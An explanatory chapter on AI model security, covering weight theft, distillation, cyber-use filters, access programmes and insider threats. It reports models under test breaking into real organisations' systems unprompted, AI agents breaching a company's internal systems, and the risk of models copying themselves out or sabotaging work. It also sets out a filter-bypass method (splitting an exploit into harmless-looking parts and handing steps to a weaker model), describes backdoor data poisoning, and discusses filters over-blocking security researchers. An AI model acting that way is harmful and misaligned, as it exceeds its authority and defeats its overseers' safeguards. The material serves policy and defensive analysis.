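Such contracts have limits, because a large AI company may refuse to accept liability for injection and a small tool supplier may be unable to pay for a leak affecting a million members. The insurer would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack, since developers publish how often their models fail. The insurer fully controls only the configuration, and in this case restricting the email tool to known addresses would have prevented the leak whatever the other two firms did.

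## Protecting model weights from theft and models from copying

The controls on the claims assistant's tools work because a fraudster can reach the model only through the insurer's software. Someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without that software. The insurer can't protect the weights, which sit on the AI company's servers, but it could still be harmed if a thief used the model to look for flaws in the insurer's systems.

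### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters, logs or account bans, and can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The developer can't patch the stolen copy or switch it off.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations) to run the model, and might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The hardware is a modest obstacle because, although two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, cloud companies rent out such chips by the hour.

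RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks apparently began with outsiders with legitimate access, so a developer has to keep track of its partners' copies as well as its own.

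### Five levels of attacker

A RAND report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed significantly. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
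|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

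Developers rarely say outright which RAND security level they meet. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it was defending against criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated state attackers or sophisticated insiders. That is close to SL3 but falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These targets are not evidence that the company has reached those levels. OpenAI has described its security controls without using RAND's scale.

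No leading developer appears to claim SL5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by the RAND report's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach it. It also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If AI agents let three people do the work of ten, defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop a ten-person criminal group. Anyone assessing a developer's claimed security level should therefore ask when testers last attacked its systems and whether they used AI.

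### What the EU Code requires

Measure 6.1 of the EU Code of Practice requires a developer to write a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the developer should expect given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The required minimum corresponds roughly to SL3. A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking would struggle to justify leaving out foreign intelligence services.

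Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the goal, including those in the Code's Appendix 4. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. It must tell the AI Office how its security compares with guidance such as RAND's report, which gives officials a common scale for comparing developers that have chosen different goals.

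Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary office security: multi-factor login, email filters, rules on USB drives and prompt software updates. It also requires developers to separate guest networks from the work network. These measures make it harder for an attacker to get in through an employee's laptop or password. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 cover measures that protect the weights themselves.

| Measure | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
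|---|---|---|
| A secure register of every device and location that stores the weights | Staff know which copies to guard or delete | Someone makes a copy without recording it |
| Access controls on those devices, with alerts | Staff learn when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage | Nobody acts on the alert in time |
| At least 256-bit encryption in storage and transit | A stolen disk or intercepted file is unreadable | The thief also steals the key |
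| Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that empties when the power goes off | No readable copy stays on a disk | An intruder reads the memory of a running machine |
| Confidential computing, where appropriate | The weights stay protected while the model runs | The chip or the approved software has a flaw |
| Restricted entry to data centres, with inspections | Outsiders can't tamper with the machines | Someone with permission to enter does |
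| Access only for people and programs that need it, reviewed at least every six months | People who change jobs lose their access | Someone misuses access between reviews |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | Staff can use the model without being able to copy the file | A flaw in the interface exposes the weights |

The register addresses a real problem. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Encrypting the main copy in a data centre does little good if someone takes home a laptop with an unprotected copy on it.

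If model weights are strongly encrypted, a thief needs the key to read them. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit keys, too many to try, so the security of the weights depends on protecting the key. The Code therefore requires developers to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to make them hard to extract.

A model's weights must be decrypted before it can answer questions, and confidential computing protects them while they are in use. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory. A key server releases the decryption key only after the processor proves with a digital signature that it is running approved software. An administrator who logs in to the machine can't read the weights in that area. The Code requires this only "as appropriate", so a developer with older chips might argue that it isn't practical yet.

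Limited interfaces are useful because few people need direct access to the model weights. An engineer testing how a model summarises claims only has to send it text and read its answers. RAND notes that most uses of a model are like this. Some researchers do need direct access to retrain the model or study how it works, and the Code requires developers to limit their number.

### What an outbound limit adds

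A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The time a thief needs to copy them is

time = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) / bits per second.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. This size is realistic, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to a listing of Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. A thief may be able to compress the file before sending it, with some loss of quality, so the table includes a version with half a byte per parameter.

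| Outbound speed | Full file, 2 terabytes | Compressed file, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

Limiting outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second gives security staff days or weeks to notice a steady stream of data and cut it off, whereas at 10 gigabits per second a thief could finish copying the model weights before anyone has read the alert. The limit only slows the theft, so it depends on someone monitoring the traffic. It must also apply to the combined traffic on all routes. If ten data centres each hold a copy of the weights and each allow 10 megabits per second, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in under two days.

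The limit is easier to apply to a model than to most secrets because its answers are small. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text every second. A very busy service might need more. Engineers who move weights between data centres certainly would, but they could use a separate channel that two people have to unlock.

### Copying a model through its answers

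A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. It opens accounts, sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because every paying customer has to receive readable answers.

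In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. In April, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

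China's embassy in Washington rejected Kratsios's accusation. The three companies do not appear to have answered Anthropic's figures in detail. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge by saying that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its training data contained some. Critics including Elon Musk replied that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic may be inconsistent, but that doesn't bear on whether the copying happened.

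Anthropic's figures are stronger evidence that the requests were made than that they improved rivals' models. At a generous 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 40 trillion training tokens in the earlier example of a large model. That is too few to replace a rival's initial training. The answers could have been valuable in later training, where a few good solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than many web pages would, but outsiders can't tell how much any of the three companies' models improved as a result.

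Copying is also hard to spot because the figures average only about 670 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a business customer. A developer has to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or near-identical questions. It can also check customers' identities and show only a summary of the model's reasoning, since the full reasoning is especially useful for training. Each of these measures burdens honest customers. For example, the insurer's assistant might send 10,000 similar requests about claim letters in a week, and an automated system could mistake this for copying and suspend the insurer's account. The insurer should tell the AI company to expect this traffic.

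It is unclear how far the Code's security duty covers distillation. The duty concerns "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Using fraudulent accounts looks like unauthorised access, but a customer who pays under its real name and trains a model on the answers is mainly breaking a contract. Nothing in Appendix 4 specifically targets that customer, although output limits would slow the copying.

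### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Encrypting model weights also leaves a developer's other secrets exposed. In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours by exploiting flaws in other suppliers' business software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the Slack messages concerned Anthropic's advanced models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*.

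Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as much less serious. It told the Post that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It also said that the 12 hours did not include several days Cathedral had spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. According to Le Monde Informatique, Anthropic said the intruders reached no user conversations or model components.

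Cathedral says it worked within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who report flaws, but Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules and overstated the risk, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Abdullahi also reports that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details.

The two accounts are largely compatible on the facts. Anthropic's is reassuring about the weights, although Cathedral apparently never tested the defences around them, but it is less reassuring about everything else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that know-how about building models, unlike weights, can't be isolated in a single file, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A Slack thread about a new training method could therefore help a rival even without any weights in it. More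 broadly, an unnamed US official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That is speculation, but a small team with AI agents did reach systems that a state would also want to read.

A developer needs to scrutinize its suppliers' software as closely as its own. The updates and access controls in Appendix 4.1 help only if the supplier also fixes flaws in its software quickly. The insurer should assume that someone who breaks into the AI company's sales system could identify the company's technical staff and send them convincing fake messages.

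### When the duty to protect weights ends

Under the Code, a developer must protect a model's weights until it securely deletes them or they become publicly available for download, so it must keep protecting a hosted model after launch. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a criminal would gain nothing by stealing a weaker model than one already available for free.

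The Code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, and the choice of test can change whether a model is exempt. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. By that measure, all three closed models became exempt that day. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time, on which Fable 5.1 had already matched or exceeded Kimi's score. By that measure, Fable 5.1 wasn't inferior and the duty to protect it continued.

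Estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones also differ. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows every day until the next open release. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap over the year on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on.

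| Estimate | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

These figures count from a closed model's launch, but the duty to protect the weights starts during development. If a developer finishes a model 60 days before launch and an open model overtakes it 93 days after launch, the finished weights need protection for 153 days, or about five months. On the private tests, the period could be nearly a year. Access reviews every six months look slow, since a model could be finished and become exempt between two reviews.

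A single overall score is a poor basis for ending the duty, because a closed model might be worse than Kimi on average but better than any open model at designing a virus. The Code says that its terms should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. So the most sensible reading is that a model is exempt only if some open model is at least as capable in every area that could cause serious harm. A developer that relies on the exemption should record which tests it used for each of the four compulsory risks.

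The exemption is also narrow, because it removes only one commitment in a voluntary code. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exception, and neither does California's requirement to describe how a developer secures unreleased weights. If the weights contain personal data, the GDPR applies however weak the model is. A small model that the insurer had fine-tuned on members' claims would be far less capable than Kimi, but a thief might still be able to extract medical details from it.

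Distillation could also shorten the duty to protect model weights. If an open-weight developer trains a model on a closed model's answers, the open model may catch up sooner, which would end the closed developer's duty. A theft could have the same effect, because once someone posts stolen weights online, any model weaker than the stolen one arguably qualifies for the exemption.

### Is it worth guarding weights that others will soon match?

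The case against strict security for model weights is that it slows research, while a patient attacker can wait three months and download a similar model for free. The highest level of security requires buildings and hardware that a company has to plan years ahead. RAND itself accepts that securing particular copies of a model that is already public has no value. Guarding Claude's weights also does nothing to stop attacks that use open models, which can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 finding that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

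The main argument for protecting weights is that defenders can use the delay to fix their systems. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in 10,000 organisations' systems, and the developer gives defenders access to it first. If they fix 1% of the remaining systems each day, about 3,900 are still vulnerable after 93 days (10,000 × 0.99^93). A thief who stole the weights on the first day could have attacked all 10,000. If defenders fix only 0.1% a day, more than 9,100 are still vulnerable after 93 days, and the delay achieves little. Protecting weights is therefore most useful when the developer also helps others prepare.

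The estimated lag also describes the past, and a developer can't know in advance when an open model will match a particular dangerous ability. A thief may take a model that is still months from launch and further ahead than anything on the market. Each model's lead is short, but closed developers keep producing new models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". The locks, encryption and monitoring that protect this year's model will also protect the next one, so it is misleading to weigh their whole cost against a single three-month lead.

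On balance, the short lag is a good reason to concentrate protection on the newest models, especially before launch, but it doesn't justify going without protection. Registers, encryption and outbound limits cost little to maintain once in place. The expensive upgrade from SL3 towards SL5 is harder to justify for a model only slightly ahead. It makes sense for developers that expect to keep producing models with dangerous abilities that no open model has, and they need to start work on the upgrade years before they know exactly what those models can do.

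## Limiting harmful use by customers and the public

Most people who want to misuse a hosted model don't need to steal its weights, because they can open an account and type a request. The developer therefore has to decide before release who may use which of the model's abilities, and enforce that decision for as long as it offers the model.

### Choosing who gets a capability

A developer can open a capability to everyone, open it with safeguards, restrict it to vetted users, or withhold it. The choice depends on how much more harm the capability lets people do than they already could with other tools, who needs it for legitimate work, and whether the developer can tell those people from attackers.

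Cybersecurity is a hard case because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang often need the same help. Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Claude Fable is for the public and has strong filters, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. After relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its filters are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
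|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Blocked until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked as a precaution |
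| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, investigating a break-in | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Defenders routinely use some of the prohibited techniques. Anthropic blocks them anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

The limits change as models and filters change. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let anyone look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which are what customers usually receive, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. The rule is sensible on average, but it would stop the health insurer from using Fable to check an email tool it had bought without the source code.

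A less capable model needs less protection. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, which is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, safeguards similar to those on its older Opus models.

### The safeguards in the order a user meets them

1. Usage terms forbid certain uses. They stop nobody by themselves, but they give the developer a contractual reason to close an account.
2. Identity checks range from a working email address to proof of who employs the user. They make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, though a criminal may use someone else's identity.
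3. Rate limits cap how much one account can ask. They slow down a person trying thousands of wordings, but not one who needs a single answer.
4. Trained refusals come from the model itself, which has learned from examples to decline harmful requests. An unusual wording can get around them.
5. Input and output filters are separate programs that check the request and the answer. They can stop an answer that the model was willing to give.
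6. Account monitoring looks for patterns over many conversations, such as a series of innocent-looking questions that add up to an attack. It often works only after the model has answered.
7. Suspension ends the customer's access. A mistaken suspension also does the most damage to an honest customer.

Measure 5.1 of the EU Code of Practice requires developers of systemic-risk models to adopt appropriate safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The European Commission lists eight examples, including trained refusals, filters and staged access (offering a capability first or only to vetted users). Usage terms are not on the list, and they would be very unlikely to meet the robustness requirement on their own.

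The Code requires a developer to tell the AI Office which safeguards it uses, how they meet the measure and what their limitations are, but it doesn't set a score that safeguards must reach. The developer must also take account of how it distributes the model. Trained refusals might be enough for a hosted model with good filters, but not for an open-weight model that anyone can retrain. The Code's introductory text encourages precise methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medical research, so blocking everything suspicious would be a poor way to comply.

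### How well current safeguards work

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 describes a filter with two stages. A small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. The probe has to use little compute because it runs on all traffic, while the language model can be slower and more careful.

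On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the filter limits users to what that model can and will do. CyberScoop notes that Opus 4.8 still has impressive, though not unique, abilities that both attackers and defenders could use. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

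Three outside organisations attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards before its release:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code with known flaws | 24 scenarios | Flaws found, but no working exploits |
| Gray Swan, questions in a chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

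Trajectory Labs obtained an exploit in four sessions by splitting the work into parts that each looked harmless and giving the decisive steps to a weaker model. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot reliably catch this. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable, which would mean Fable added little, but it reports no test of this.

The results are good evidence that breaking the filters takes skill and patience, but weaker evidence on whether the filters would stop a well-funded attacker with months to work. Anthropic also chose the contracted testers and published their results itself.

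The system card reports separate tests of trained refusals, with the filters off. Testers gave the model single harmful requests in seven languages and counted how often its answer avoided helping. Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time through Anthropic's developer interface (the API) and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai. The difference comes from the site's system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The instructions led to few wrong refusals, with the model refusing 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects on claude.ai and none through the API. Anthropic grades strictly, and some of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

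### What caution costs honest users

Filters block far more legitimate work than those figures suggest. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Many of these blocks are deliberate, because Anthropic sets the filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin".

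The filters affect people who work in security most. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". The filters also affect other users. paddo reports that they lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to hacking.

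In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defends the filters by arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos. Without the filters, users would have had the older Opus model for all of their requests instead of about 5% of them. This is a fair answer to a programmer who is occasionally interrupted, but it doesn't help a security researcher whose whole job falls within the 5%.

Developers also have political reasons to block too much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the US export controls that took both models offline in June. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.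 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though this is little evidence of how well it blocks other techniques. The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of bypasses from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. If existing tools can do everything the bypass allows, the score is zero. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would probably have scored low. A shared scale could prevent another worldwide shutdown over a minor bypass, but only if the government accepts the scores and someone other than the developer checks them.

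Developers can loosen filters once they have evidence from real use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when very few users mean harm. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

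- Real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The filter raises about 10,100 alerts a day, and only about 1% of them are real. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need about 105 full-time reviewers. Automatically suspending every flagged account would punish about 100 innocent customers for each guilty one.

A second stage has to remove nearly all the false alarms without losing many real ones. The table shows two possible second stages that each keep 95% of the real alarms.

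| | Malicious | Innocent | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first filter | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| After a second stage that keeps 1% of false alarms | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| After a second stage that keeps 0.1% of false alarms | 94 | 10 | 90% |

The weaker of these second stages leaves 194 alerts, which two reviewers could check in a day. Even with the stronger one, about one in ten unreviewed suspensions would be a mistake, so a person should review each case before the company closes an account.

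Such accuracy is harder to achieve in the second stage than in the first, because the innocent conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that look suspicious. An insurance investigator asking how criminals forge medical invoices may look much like a forger. If the second stage checks the same text for the same warning signs, it will repeat the first stage's mistakes. It needs new information, such as the account's history, the customer's line of business or proof that the customer owns the system it wants to test.

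The developer can also match its response to how confident it is that a request is malicious. Sending a suspicious request to a weaker model does little harm to an honest user, so a filter whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful for this. If Fable's filters were triggered in 5% of the 10 million conversations, they would flag 500,000, of which at most 100 would be malicious. A flag would then be a reasonable basis for giving a more cautious answer, but not for accusing anyone.

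The example also assumes that attackers try only once. As with prompt injection, repeated attempts make success more likely. But dozens of failed attempts from one account are easy to notice, so filters work better alongside rate limits and account monitoring.

### Monitoring and privacy

Account monitoring requires the developer to keep conversations, and sometimes to let people read them. thezvi reports that Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable. An insurer whose contract bars the AI company from storing any data would have to give up that protection or use a different model.

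Keeping conversations is most useful against attacks spread over several days or accounts, because a filter that retains nothing after each conversation can't connect the parts. But nearly all stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and many contain medical or financial details. In the example above, staff who read every alert from the first filter would read about 3.65 million innocent conversations a year. With the weaker second stage they would read about 36,500, so a better second stage protects privacy as well as saving labour.

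Some checks don't require anyone to read or store conversations. A probe can examine a conversation while the model is answering and keep a record only if it finds something. A language model can also summarise patterns across many accounts without showing staff the individual messages. Anthropic used a similar method to test its filters on samples of real traffic.

The most defensible arrangement is to run automatic checks on every conversation, keep full records only for capabilities that could do serious harm, and let staff read a conversation only after a second stage has confirmed the suspicion. This would miss some patient attackers. That is acceptable for a claims assistant that handles medical records, because it gives an attacker little that a general chatbot doesn't. The developer has a better reason to insist on keeping full records for a model that can write working exploits,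 provided the developer tells customers before they sign up.

### Who gets the most powerful hacking tools

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large jump in capabilities, and offered it to a limited group of partners for defensive work. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that it went to about 150 organisations. The company's caution had some basis, since Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

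In June Anthropic had no clear timeline for a standard way to apply for access to Mythos. By November organisations could apply through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI opened its programme to a wider group of defenders earlier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels in May:

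| Level | Who it is for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised penetration tests and similar work |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. A criminal who took over an approved account would therefore benefit more from the looser restrictions than from any added skill, so OpenAI requires approved users to have phishing-resistant logins. Trusted Access still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.

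A customer who passes vetting can still misuse the model. For example, a penetration tester with permission to attack one company's network might ask the model about attacking another's. The model usually can't verify such permission, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A stronger control would limit each approved account to a list of systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

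Partners' suppliers and contractors are another weak point. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A developer that approves 150 organisations also depends on how well each of them manages its accounts.

Critics object that private companies now choose who may defend themselves with the best tools. Officials have some influence, and in June they approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. But a company that a developer rejects has no obvious right of appeal. A small hospital or an independent researcher may find it harder to prove good intentions than a large security firm with a sales contact. Anthropic also has a commercial conflict, because it decides which security companies may use Mythos while selling its own product,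 Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan customers' code for flaws.

Developers can argue that somebody has to choose who gets access, and that they can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw access within minutes. Claude Security also gives every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan some of Mythos's benefits without direct access to the model. These are good reasons to let developers run the access programmes, but not to let them keep the rules secret. A developer could publish its criteria, decide on applications within a fixed time, explain rejections and let someone outside the sales team hear appeals. Published criteria would help some impostors prepare, so the developer could keep secret how it detects false documents.

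### After the weights are public

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run it without these safeguards. Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because guardrails are only modestly effective even on hosted models and open models are already powerful enough for many purposes.

The developer's main opportunity to limit harmful use is therefore before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and it can retrain a copy of the model, as an attacker would, to see what the model can do without its refusals. Measure 5.1 lists this kind of attack among those that safeguards should withstand. Because publishing the weights is irreversible, the developer can also offer the model only as a hosted service at first and publish the weights later if experience shows that the risk is acceptable.

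After a model is released, most of the remaining controls belong to other organizations. Cloud companies can close the accounts of customers who run attacks from rented machines. Software makers can fix flaws sooner, laboratories that make DNA to order can check their orders, and banks can delay suspicious payments. These measures work whichever model the criminal used, but they don't stop someone from making abusive images on a home computer.

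Open models also weaken the case for filters on closed ones. If Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, can find the same flaws as Fable, blocking Fable mostly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic accepts this reasoning and aims to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. But every developer could cite another's release as a reason to relax its own rules. Before removing a safeguard, a developer should therefore compare its model with what attackers can actually do using an open one, including the skill and computing power they would need.

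### When a deployer resells access

Measure 5.1 applies to a model's developer, so if another company builds a chatbot on the hosted model and sells it to others, that company's duties to prevent misuse come mostly from its contract with the developer. Anthropic, for example, requires business customers that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards.

The reseller's most important job is to replace protections that the developer's own website provides. Safety can differ more between the API and claude.ai in longer conversations than in single requests. In longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time through the API without a system prompt and every time on claude.ai. Anthropic's production filters would reduce these failures, but the company still encourages businesses that use its API to write their own safety instructions. A reseller should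 test its finished product in the same way, because the developer's published scores may come from a different set-up.

It should also:

- pass the developer's usage terms on to its own customers and enforce them;
- give each user a separate code, so that the developer can report or block one person without shutting down the whole service;
- set its own rate limits and respond quickly when the developer reports misuse;
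- keep any vetted access for the staff and purposes the developer approved, and never resell it.

The separate codes matter most to a small reseller. If 50,000 users share one account and three of them try to write malware, the developer sees one customer repeatedly trying to break the rules and may suspend everyone.

The health insurer should take most of the same steps because it gives its members access to a model, even though it doesn't sell that access. Its task is easier than a general chatbot company's because it can restrict the assistant to insurance questions. The software can then reject a request for malware as off-topic, without judging whether the member meant harm. Medical questions need more care, since a member with diabetes has a good reason to ask about injections. The assistant could refer such questions to a nurse, and the insurer shouldn't count them as attempted misuse.

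## Controlling use and testing inside the developer

The filters and identity checks that limit customers do much less to limit the developer's own staff. Some employees can use unreleased models, run versions without safeguards and change the systems that run them. They need much of this access, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter blocks its attempts. But it gives a dishonest employee a level of access that an outside thief might need months to get. The models are also a risk, as in 2026, when models under test broke into real organisations' systems without anyone asking them to.

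### Insiders under the EU Code

Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code of Practice covers insider threats at developers of systemic-risk models. It includes models that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The main measures are:

- Background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights. A check may turn up a past offence, but it can't predict how someone will respond to a bribe or a threat next year.
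- Training that helps staff recognise and report insider threats. This works only if people trust that reporting a colleague, or a manager, won't cost them their job.
- Isolation of models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model's code can reach.
- Checks for tampered training data. An insider could add documents that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a secret phrase. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so the developer also needs a record of who added or changed each dataset.

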